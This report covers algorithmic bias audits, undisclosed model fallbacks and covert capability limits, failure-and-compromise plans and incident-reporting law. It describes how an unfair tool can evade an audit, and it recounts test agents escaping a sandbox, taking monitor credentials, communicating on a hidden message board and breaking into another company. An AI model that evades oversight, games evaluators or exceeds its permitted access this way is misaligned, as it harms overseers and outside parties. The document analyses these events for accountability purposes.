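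The law's main problem was that the city did not know which employers were using the tools, and better metrics would not have fixed that. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit their audits to the enforcement agency, which would publish them all in one place. This would stop employers from quietly replacing old results, but the city would still need a way to identify employers that submit nothing.

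### General-purpose models and US procurement

Developers rely on benchmarks to test general-purpose models for bias, because these models have no single decision to test. One example is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which OpenAI used in its 2025 system card for GPT-5 and Anthropic used in its card for Claude Opus 4.5. A typical question describes a grandfather and his grandson in a phone shop and asks which of them found the phone confusing. In one version the text doesn't say, so the correct answer is "unknown". In another, the text makes clear that it was the grandson. A model that always answered "unknown" would get every question of the first kind right and every one of the second kind wrong, so a system card should give both scores.

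Employers can learn little about bias in hiring from these scores. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three language models on real CVs and job descriptions, changing only the names. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the tests and names associated with women in 11%. A company that builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose model should run a similar test itself, whatever the model's BBQ score.

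Model cards for downloadable models often contain less. Puhlfürß and colleagues suggest this may be partly because ethical considerations were a vague topic at the end of the original format.

Developers have also begun to report political bias. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts, each pair covering the same issue from opposing political positions. A model does well if its two answers are equally helpful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, slightly below Google's and xAI's models at the time. However, Anthropic chose the topics and used its own model as the main grader.

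"Bias" has this political sense in US government procurement. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that should not shape a model's answers. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these principles and failed to correct the problem, the vendor pays to remove the model.

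The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procurement policies. Vendors must provide an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can request more, such as the results of bias tests, but the guidance does not set a metric or a pass mark.

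A model could satisfy these rules and still rank CVs by race, because the rules do not require anyone to compare how it treats different groups. The rules could also discourage some corrections for bias. If a developer trains a model to give equal scores to men and women with the same CV, an agency might regard this as neutral or as ideological. The order permits ideological judgements that users can readily see, so it is probably safest for a vendor to describe the correction in its system card.

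### Passing an audit without being fair

Some New York audits were very unlikely to find bias. Employers may use test data if they have too few real records, and 16% of the audit reports did so. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that used randomly generated applicant scores, and another whose test data produced identical selection rates for every group. Random scores are unrelated to race or sex, so they will make almost any tool look fair.

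Real data can also be misleading, because the law lets auditors combine records from several employers. Suppose ten employers use the same tool, and each has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. Nine select 30 from each group, and the tenth selects 30 from group A and 15 from group B. The combined impact ratio is 0.95 (28.5% divided by 30%). The tenth employer could publish that figure, although its own ratio is 0.50.

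Missing information is the most common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the auditor left them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could change the results. If a group has n known applicants, s of whom are selected, and x missing applicants, its true selection rate lies between s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x). In the worked example, 100 missing applicants could put group B's selection rate anywhere from 14% to 47%, and its impact ratio from 0.47 to 1.58.

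These limits are extreme because they assume that all the missing applicants belong to group B. If so, 70% of the published ratios that Gerchick's team could check might really be below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, 28% would be below 0.8.

In 2020 Kazuto Fukuchi and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer can choose records from its own data so that the sample appears both fair and random, and that outsiders would find this difficult to detect. If the hiring tool's developer left out 60 of the 158 rejected applicants in group B, the tool would appear to have selected 42 of 140, or 30%, the same rate as in group A. The developer could also recognise the auditor's test applications, perhaps because they all arrive from one account, and score them with a fairer version of the model.

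| How an unfair tool passes | What the auditor would need |
|---|---|
| Random or hand-picked test data | A random sample that the auditor draws from the full log of real decisions |
| Results combined across employers | Separate results for each employer, at the cut-off it uses |
| Applicants with no recorded group | The number missing, and how many of them the tool selected |
| Rejected applicants left out | The employer's own records of who applied |
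| A fairer version during the audit | Permission to resubmit past applications and compare the new scores with the logged ones |
| Unfair labels for "qualified" | Independent ratings of a sample of rejected applicants |

Most of these checks do not require the model's weights. White-box access would help the auditor find out why a tool treats two groups differently, for example because it has learned to use postcodes as a substitute for ethnic origin. The decision log is more useful for showing that a difference exists.

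New York's rules do not guarantee access to either. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules let the auditor or a standards body decide how to examine the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The employer hires the auditor, but most employers rent their tools, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor the auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's software or training data. An employer that wants a meaningful audit should therefore secure the auditor's access in its contract with the vendor before it starts using the tool.

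## Disclosing when another model answers or a request is blocked

A hiring tool that runs on a rented model may not score every applicant with the same model, though auditors usually assume it does. A toxicologist's CV could trigger a safeguard against poisons, and a weaker model would then score it, or the tool might return no score. Unless the supplier discloses the switch, the employer and the auditor would probably treat the weaker model's score as an ordinary one.

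### How a model fallback works

A model fallback starts with a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks each request for restricted topics. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and saved memories, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Text that the user did not write can therefore trigger a fallback.

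If the system sends a flagged request to a substitute model, that model has its own safeguards and may refuse too. A classifier can also interrupt an answer partway through. The substitute sometimes continues from the unfinished text, so a single reply can contain text from two models.

The developer decides how cautious the classifier is. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, to make it less likely that a harmful one gets through. It calls this a "safety margin".

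If a flagged message switches a conversation to a substitute model, the Claude apps stay on that model until the user switches back. Businesses that send requests from their own software through the API can turn on automatic fallback. After a flagged message triggers it, later requests in the same conversation may go straight to the substitute for about an hour, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*.

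### What a full disclosure contains

A supplier that rents a chatbot built on Tern to a pharmacy might disclose its fallback like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger categories | Weapons, hacking, poisoning |
| Substitute model | Tern Mini 1.4; if that model also refuses, the customer sees a refusal |
| Notice to the user | A line above the answer naming the model that wrote it |
| Machine-readable reason | A category code with every refusal and every switch |
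| Logs | The model requested, the model that answered, the category and the time |
| Rates | 1.2% of requests in November, with a figure for each category |
| False positives | Reviewers judged 410 of 500 randomly chosen flagged requests to be harmless |

The reason has to be machine-readable so that the pharmacy's software can act on it, for example by passing the customer to a pharmacist. On its own API, Anthropic returns a refusal as a successful response, so a monitoring system that only checks for errors will miss it.

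A supplier that reports a false positive rate should explain how it calculated the number, because the term could mean either of two figures. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful, and the classifier flags 5,000, including all 100 harmful ones. It has flagged 4.9% of the harmless conversations, but 98% of the conversations it flagged are harmless. The supplier should also say whether it counted requests or conversations, because a classifier that flags 1% of requests at random will flag at least one request in about 18% of 20-request conversations.

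### What Anthropic hid in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave selected partners Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.8 would answer in Fable's place when requests were about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or were suspected attempts at distillation (training another model on Fable's outputs to copy its abilities). Anthropic would tell users each time, and expected these safeguards to trigger in less than 5% of sessions.

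A further safeguard targeted work on frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage in the 319-page system card that disclosed it. Fable would still answer these requests, but less effectively and without telling the user that it was doing so. Anthropic could do this by changing the prompt, altering the model's internal activity as it ran, or fine-tuning a small number of weights.

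Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those few customers could be large. If all of the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and they used Fable as much as the average customer, the safeguard would have weakened the responses to 30% of their requests. The share would be lower if they were heavier users.

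Press accounts disagree about what Anthropic did without telling users. WinBuzzer describes a hidden safeguard against distillation, while Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* describes a quiet switch to a lesser model. Anthropic's documents contradict both. In the launch announcement, Anthropic promised to notify users in distillation cases, and the original system card stated that, for frontier development, "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model". The system card passage exempted no product, so the frontier development safeguard apparently applied in both the apps and the API.

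Anthropic's launch-day guide for developers, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), is consistent with this. It lists refusal codes for cybersecurity, biology and attempts to extract the model's reasoning, but none for frontier development. The guide also shows a smaller gap in the visible safeguards. If a classifier blocked a request before a streamed answer began, nothing in the stream marked the switch to another model, so developers had to check the name of the answering model or the usage record.

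### The objections and the reversal

Most critics objected to the secrecy. A user who received a deliberately weakened answer could mistake it for the model's best attempt and build on it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). He also warned that it could silently damage research, including his own. The open-model researcher Nathan Lambert called it "anti-science". In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use the visible cybersecurity and biology filters, although they seemed oversensitive.

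Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, feared that people using AI to study diseases would lose help with the AI part of their work.

Anthropic agreed to disclose the restriction but kept it in place. By 10 June it had told Goldman that it would make the safeguard visible, and it apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". The next day it announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason for each refusal. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the notice but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

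Anthropic also rewrote the relevant parts of the system card. The current *System Card* (2026) lists the changes in a changelog and mentions that the first safeguard modified the model's capabilities as it ran. It no longer contains the original description, which readers have to find in quotations elsewhere.

Anthropic suspended both models on 12 June in response to US export controls, leaving little time to see whether the new notice worked. Fable returned on 1 July with a stricter cybersecurity classifier, which Anthropic acknowledged would flag more harmless requests during routine coding.

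### Current practice for Claude models

Anthropic now documents a different response for each category and model. The Claude apps handle flagged requests as follows, according to the help page for Fable and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Category | Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
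| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback; safeguards similar to Opus 4.8's |
| Frontier model development | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The apps display a notice and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. If users turn off automatic switching, a blocked request pauses the conversation. On the API, businesses have to turn fallback on. The response then names the answering model, gives the category that caused the switch, if there is one, and records each attempt. When a later request goes straight to the substitute, the answer has no marker, but the usage record still shows the substitution.

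Anthropic also charges for requests refused in biology, frontier development and reasoning extraction, even if the model produced no output. It says this disrupts attempts to get round its safeguards at scale, and that these categories have few false positives. It doesn't publish the false-positive rates, so a customer with a large bill for harmless requests that were refused cannot tell whether this is unusual.

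The figures Anthropic does publish are hard to compare. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a new classifier reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing, which could mean a fall from 1,000 to 150 or from 100 to 15. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but does not say how many it misses. Readers can tell that the safeguard has become less intrusive, but not how accurate it is.

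### OpenAI's routing of sensitive chats

OpenAI had a similar dispute in September 2025. It announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Later that month, users who had selected GPT-4o noticed that a different model was answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system switched models for individual messages and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

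Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI chose the substitute because it expected better answers to people in distress, not because the substitute was less capable. But users had chosen one model and received another, and many of them valued GPT-4o's manner more than its test scores.

Telling users only when they ask is weak notice, because they first have to suspect a switch. People in acute distress are especially unlikely to check. OpenAI kept this approach when it adjusted the routing in October 2025. Its removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 ended that complaint but did not settle whether a product should announce a switch. The same month, OpenAI began sending some cybersecurity requests from its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, to the older GPT-5.2.

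A label on the answer would be clearer. If a company worries that a prominent warning would upset someone in distress, it could put the model's name in small type below the reply and record the reason in the user's account.

### The effect on test scores

Model fallback also makes benchmark scores harder to interpret. Suppose the main model would solve 60% of tasks and the substitute 40%, and 15% of tasks fall back. If the flagged tasks are no harder than the others, the observed score is:

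0.85 × 60% + 0.15 × 40% = 57%

An evaluator who counts each flagged task as a failure would report 51%, and one who leaves those tasks out would report 60%. The 57% figure is the best guide for someone using an app that switches models automatically, while the 51% figure suits an API customer that hasn't set up a fallback. The 60% figure best reflects the main model's ability, but it covers only the tasks that the classifier allowed.

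Flagged tasks are often not typical. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Anthropic reports 88.0% for Mythos 5, 82.7% for Opus 4.8 and 84.3% for Fable 5, with 20.9% of Fable's trials falling back to Opus. Averaging the Mythos and Opus scores, weighted by the share of trials that did not and did fall back, would give Fable 86.9%. The 2.6-point shortfall could mean that the flagged tasks were unusually hard for Opus, or that changing models partway through a task hurt performance. Some of it could also be chance, since there were only 445 trials.

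Some benchmarks are almost useless for a model with a fallback. ProgramBench requires a model to rebuild a program from its compiled form, a task that Fable's cybersecurity classifiers block. Anthropic therefore published a score for Mythos but not for Fable. A customer who saw only the Mythos score might buy Fable for a job that would fall back to Opus.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how independent evaluators handled the problem differently. Artificial Analysis found that about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index fell back, and included the substitute's answers in the score. Vals AI published two sets of results, one with fallback and one that counted refusals as failures. Fable's score on the overall index was 75.14% with fallback and 74.92% without. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, removing fallback lowered its score from 93.18% to 55.56% and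 its rank from second to 94th, so Opus must have supplied the correct answers to roughly 38% of the questions.

Agents' Last Exam, which tests long tasks, reported that Fable refused about 35% of them. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, while tasks diverted to Opus had a pass rate of 17.6%. The combined pass rate was 22.0%. If 35% of the tasks had been diverted, the combined rate would have been 21.0%, so the published figures may not all cover the same tasks.

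Small differences in ranking can depend on the method. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that a later version of the Artificial Analysis index scored Opus 5 at 61 and Fable 5 "with fallback" at 60. These scores alone do not show which model is more capable when no safeguard intervenes. They also go out of date when the classifier changes. After the August update to the biology safeguards, Fable may answer more of the GPQA questions itself, even with the same weights.

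Evaluators need software that records each switch. Inspect is a widely used tool from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect normally passes a refusal on for scoring, where it typically gets zero and looks like a genuine failure. Evaluators can instead make the test stop with an error, or name a substitute model to retry the request. If a substitute is used, Inspect records both models and the number of fallbacks for each test item, and its viewer can filter the affected items.

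UK AISI states in its Inspect documentation that the API does not report why the first model refused once a substitute has answered. This may be out of date, because Anthropic has since added the refusal category to its response format, which had no such field at launch. The documentation also lists Opus 4.8 as the only permitted substitute for Fable 5, while the Claude apps use Opus 5 for biology. A biology test in Inspect may therefore measure a different pair of models from the one that app users get.

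### Detecting an undisclosed substitute

Researchers have tried to detect model substitution from outputs alone. In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin sent the same prompts to commercial services and to trusted copies of Meta's open-weight Llama models, and compared the answers statistically. They found that 11 of the 31 services produced a different distribution of answers from Meta's released weights. In their experiments, the test usually detected a range of changes to a model with an average of ten samples per prompt.

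A difference in answers does not prove that a company swapped the model. The company may have compressed the weights to save money or changed a setting. The method also requires a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders do not have for a closed model such as Fable. They can compare this week's answers with last week's, but they will miss a substitution made before their first comparison.

In 2025 Will Cai and colleagues tested several ways to detect whether a provider has substituted one model for another. Methods that relied on text outputs worked poorly when the substitute was a compressed version of the original or when the provider used it for only some requests. Asking a model to identify itself is also unreliable, because it can be wrong about its name or be instructed to give a false one. Cai's team suggested using secure hardware that can prove which model ran, but this needs the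 provider's cooperation.

A rare, targeted intervention is particularly hard to find. If a safeguard affects 0.03% of requests, an auditor would have to send about 10,000 random requests for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once, and would then have to recognise a weakened answer among the responses.

A weakened model is much easier to detect if the auditor knows which topic is restricted. If the normal model solves 60% of tasks on that topic and the weakened one solves 40%, an auditor would need to test each on about 100 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But this requires access to the model without the safeguard, which is why the system card mattered so much in June. Users learned about the hidden intervention through Anthropic's disclosure rather than through detection.

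### Should users be told?

Anthropic's best argument for silence was that attackers can probe a visible safeguard. Each notice shows whether the classifier reacted, so they can gradually work out what triggers it. In the statement Willison quotes, Anthropic added that a visible safeguard has to be more robust, which takes time, while an invisible one can be narrower, with fewer false positives, and ready sooner. Anthropic warned that after the change, users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

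The argument is less convincing because Anthropic used visible fallbacks from the first day for cybersecurity and biology, where it feared serious attacks and weapons. If notice was acceptable there, it is hard to see why frontier model development needed secrecy. Anthropic could say that it had more time to make those classifiers robust, but that would justify delaying the release or accepting a broader filter for a while, not giving customers weakened answers without telling them.

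Secrecy also makes false positives harder to correct. Anthropic asks users to report harmless requests that its safeguards block and uses the reports to improve the classifiers, but users cannot report an intervention they don't know about. Anthropic may have been right that its hidden safeguard made few mistakes, but the people best placed to notice them could not.

An attacker who receives a poor answer can try again or use another model, but an engineer who trusts a weakened answer may spend weeks on a faulty design, and a researcher may publish a result about the wrong system. The provider can discourage probing without misleading anyone, for example by charging for refusals, limiting repeated attempts and suspending accounts.

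Most users need to know only that a biology safeguard triggered and that Opus 5 wrote the answer. The provider can leave the classifier's threshold, its training examples and the phrase that triggered it out of the notice, and show them to an auditor bound to confidentiality. The auditor could also check whether the published false positive rate is correct.

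## Stating what the system does when it fails or is compromised

A label naming the substitute model helps only while the safeguards work and nobody has tampered with them. To cover failures and tampering, a provider or deployer can write a failure and compromise statement in advance. This short document sets out how the organisation will detect each kind of problem, what the system will do next, who will be told and how normal service will be restored.

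### Writing the statement

Suppose a city benefits office uses an assistant built on Tern. The assistant reads each claim for housing support and recommends a decision, which a caseworker checks. The office and its supplier might agree on this statement:

| Case | Detection signal | Fallback state | Who hears, and how fast | Return to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | A warning about a dataset in the bill of materials, or refusals above 20% for two days | Earlier version trained without the data; otherwise caseworkers decide | Office within 4 hours; affected claimants within 5 working days | Retrain, repeat all tests, recheck past refusals |
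| Hostile instructions in a claimant's document | Text addressed to the model, or an attempt to use a tool the task does not need | Refuse the document; a caseworker reads it | Security team within 30 minutes; supplier the same day | Test the new filter on 200 planted documents |
| Stolen weights | An unexplained large transfer, or a copy online | Keep running with tighter limits on use | Office within 24 hours; regulators by the legal deadline | Replace credentials; retest safeguards against someone who has the weights |
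| Hijacked account | A change to the system prompt that nobody approved | Stop, and cancel every key the account holds | Office within 30 minutes | Restore the prompt from an offline copy; recheck decisions since the first suspicious login |
| Outage of a component | No response from document search for 60 seconds | Reduced function: no recommendations on claims that need a search | Staff at once; public after 2 hours | Resume after 15 minutes without errors |
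| Outage of the monitor | A test alert, sent every 5 minutes, fails to arrive | Stop taking new claims | On-call engineer within 5 minutes | Restart the monitor and run it over the records from the gap |

A signal should be specific enough for someone to check later whether it occurred. The office can look up whether refusals exceeded 20%, but "unusual activity" is too vague to check. The signal should also come from something the attacker cannot reach. When OpenAI's test agents broke into parts of its network in July 2026, they obtained credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

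A time limit such as "within 24 hours" needs a starting point, because it could run from the theft, the first alert or the day an investigation confirms what happened, and these may be weeks apart. The first alert is usually the best choice, because the organisation cannot postpone it by investigating slowly. If the cause is still unknown, the organisation can say so in an early notice.

Weight theft is an unusual kind of compromise because shutting down the service does not recover the weights. The thief can run the copy without the supplier's filters and use it to practise attacks on the original. Shutting down the service makes sense only if the attacker may still have access to the system or the safeguards no longer work.

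Recovery tools can fail as well. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company tried to analyse records of an intrusion with commercial AI models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers, and it advises others to have such a model vetted and ready. The benefits office should name the tools it will use in an emergency and test them beforehand.

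### Choosing a fallback state

| Fallback state | Safer choice when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | An attacker may control the system, or a wrong action would be hard to undo | People lose a service they depend on |
| Refuse | The system can identify the affected requests | It misses some of them |
| Reduced function | One component has failed and the rest do not depend on it | The remaining functions use the same faulty data |
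| Hand over to a person | Each decision matters and can wait a little | Too few staff, who start approving claims without reading them |
| Earlier version | A recent update caused the problem and its date is known | The old version has the same flaw, or lacks later security fixes |

The right fallback depends on the cause of the failure as well as the service. Reverting to an earlier version would fix a bad update but would not help against a hijacked account, because the attacker could alter the old version too. Limiting an assistant to summaries would not help if a hostile document has compromised it, because a summary of that document is no safer than a recommendation based on it.

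When the cause is unclear, the office should start with the more cautious state and relax it later, because it can pay a claim a day late but may never recover money sent to a fraudster. In a service where delay is dangerous, such as ambulance dispatch, stopping the system completely could be worse than running a degraded service, so people need to be ready to take over at once.

### A model withdrawn at noon

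At noon on a Monday, the supplier warns the benefits office that someone planted harmful documents in the training data of the assistant's current version, which the office has used for 20 working days. The supplier has no clean earlier version, so the office withdraws the assistant. The office has 400 claims pending, and its six caseworkers can decide 60 a day without the assistant.

At 60 claims a day, the office would clear a backlog of 400 in 6.7 working days, but only if nobody else applied. If 100 new claims arrive each day, the backlog reaches 420 by Monday evening and 580 by Friday evening. If a clean version arrives the following Monday and allows the office to decide 150 claims a day, the backlog falls by 50 a day. Clearing it takes about 12 working days, so a one-week withdrawal disrupts the service for more than three weeks.

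The order of decisions matters a great deal to claimants. If the assistant stayed offline and caseworkers took claims by date, someone who applied on Friday evening would wait almost ten working days, even if they were about to lose their home. Suppose instead that caseworkers decide urgent claims first, and that a tenth of claims are urgent. The office has 40 of these at noon and receives another five that afternoon. Caseworkers can decide 30 on Monday and the other 15 on Tuesday morning. New urgent claims then take ten decisions a day, leaving 50 for everyone else.

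At 60 claims a day, each caseworker has 45 minutes per claim in a working day of seven and a half hours. Managers may be tempted to ask for faster decisions, but keeping up with 100 new claims a day would cut this to 27 minutes. A promise that "a person will decide" therefore means more if the office also limits how many claims each person handles.

The office must also deal with the claims it has already decided. At 100 a day, it made 2,000 decisions with the poisoned version. Rechecking them all would take its caseworkers 33 working days. If 15% were refusals, it could start with those 300, since those applicants may have gone without money they were owed. Three caseworkers borrowed from another office, each checking ten claims a day, would finish the refusals in two weeks. Checking a random sample of the approvals would show whether the rest need rechecking too.

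The office could publish this notice on Monday afternoon:

> At noon today we stopped using our claims assistant because someone had tampered with the data it learned from. Caseworkers are now deciding every claim. If you have no money for food or are facing eviction, you can call us today and we will decide your claim by tomorrow evening. If you applied before noon, you should get a decision by Thursday of next week. Within two weeks, we will recheck the 300 claims we refused in the past four weeks. You can still appeal in the meantime. Every Friday we will publish the number of people waiting.

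The notice gives an attacker almost nothing useful. It does not identify the dataset, the harmful documents or the test that exposed them.

### What the rules require

Deciding on public benefits is a high-risk use under the EU AI Act, so from December 2027 new systems that do this will have to meet Article 15's rules on faults and attacks, which allow but do not require a fail-safe plan. Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing the system be able to halt it in a safe state, using a stop button or similar procedure. Halting the system could still leave 400 people waiting for their rent money, because Article 14 does not require a plan for handling the unfinished work.

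A separate set of rules covers reporting after something goes wrong.

| Rule | Reportable event | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Normally 15 days | National authorities |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | AI Office; national authorities as appropriate |
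| EU Code of Practice | The same, sorted by type | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority |

These duties depend mostly on the harm a failure causes. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 lists temporary downtime as an incident or malfunction, but the provider has to report it only if it leads to one of the serious harms in the Act. The provider would probably not have to report a day without the claims assistant, but might have to report 300 wrongly refused claims, because serious incidents include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

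The most practical text is the United Kingdom's voluntary AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, published in January 2025. It calls for developers and operators to create and test incident and recovery plans, and to make sure they can restore a "known good state". It also recommends that they support users during an incident and write the arrangements into contracts. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* works through examples that include a hospital's chatbot and a local council's planning assistant. The guide leaves methods of verifying compliance to standards and certification bodies.

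ETSI, a European standards organisation, based its technical specification TS 104 223 and later a European Standard, EN 304 223, on the Code. A benefits office could require its supplier to follow the standard. It should also ask for the recovery plan and the date it was last tested, because a supplier may have a plan that it has never tried.

Very little of this reaches the people affected. The deployer of a high-risk system should find the stop procedure in the instructions for use, but the provider does not have to include its full recovery plan there. California exempts incident reports from public records requests and will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, starting in 2027. SB 53 does require large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but a very general description is enough.

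### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' hacking ability. No product that customers were using failed, but the incident is a good test of what a leading developer discloses when its own controls fail.

Less than two months earlier, on 28 May, OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it presented as its framework under SB 53. The document lists ways OpenAI might learn of an incident, including automated monitoring, staff, users and the press. Response teams would investigate and, "if necessary", contain the problem. The document does not name a fallback state, a time limit or a signal that would stop a test.

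By then, an OpenAI team had seen test agents reach the internet without permission. The public did not learn of this, or of later warnings, until August.

| Event | Date in 2026 | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| A team at OpenAI sees agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet | About 26 May | August |
| An alert leads to a cybersecurity test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop | 27 June | August |
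| OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service; it resumes tests two days later | 5 July | August |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| OpenAI connects its models to the break-in and tells Hugging Face | 20 July | 21 July |
| OpenAI finds that agents also used accounts on four other services | July | 28 July |

Hugging Face reported the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. It told users what the intruder had reached and what remained uncertain, and advised them to replace their access tokens and check recent activity on their accounts. OpenAI also acted quickly once it understood what had happened, contacting Hugging Face about a day after an alert on 19 July and making its role public the next day. But there had been an earlier alert on 27 June, which left OpenAI two weeks to stop the tests before the break-in began.

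In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but gave no date and did not mention the earlier alerts. It described the findings as preliminary and added to them on 28 and 29 July. Fortune (2026) contrasted the seven-bullet update of 28 July with the 23-page report Hugging Face published at about the same time. OpenAI also announced on 28 July that it had deactivated the unreleased model involved. It shut down another version from the same family the following day and disclosed this in its full report on 26 August.

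In that report, OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It said the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents had not understood the significance of the message board in early July. The admission is useful because it shows that the alarms worked and that the failure was in the decisions that followed.

### What METR examined

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its own findings the same day in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

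The investigation corrected part of OpenAI's first account. On 21 July, OpenAI had said the models were looking for test solutions, but METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. METR also found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack, figures that OpenAI's first statement did not include.

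OpenAI chose the dates that METR could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own network, the company's response and its planned fixes were out of scope. The public therefore has independent evidence of what the agents did, but relies mostly on OpenAI's account of what its staff knew and how they reacted.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report and limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the data. It acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and editing choices, but it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI deserves credit for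 inviting the team back twice, the second time to provide a fuller set of transcripts after METR pointed out gaps.

### Did OpenAI have to report it?

OpenAI published most of this voluntarily. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

Whether California's AI law covers the OpenAI incident is less clear than some press accounts suggest. KQED reports in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and expressly excludes this kind of test. But Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point to a fourth category that requires no harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get round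 controls, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes only evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, not deception.

Arnold and Llerena think the hardest part to prove is that catastrophic risk increased. They also object that a developer may have to finish investigating before it knows whether it must report, and that the report needs little more than a date and a short summary. They suggest a simple notice first and a detailed report later, covering unexpected or dangerous behaviour even if nobody has been hurt.

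Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the incident probably falls outside the EU's reporting rules, because the main model was never on the market and Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts testing before release. The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and which OpenAI sells to customers, although the company was testing it with reduced safeguards. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which arguably includes a test that reaches another company's servers. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the AI Office has since requested information from OpenAI.

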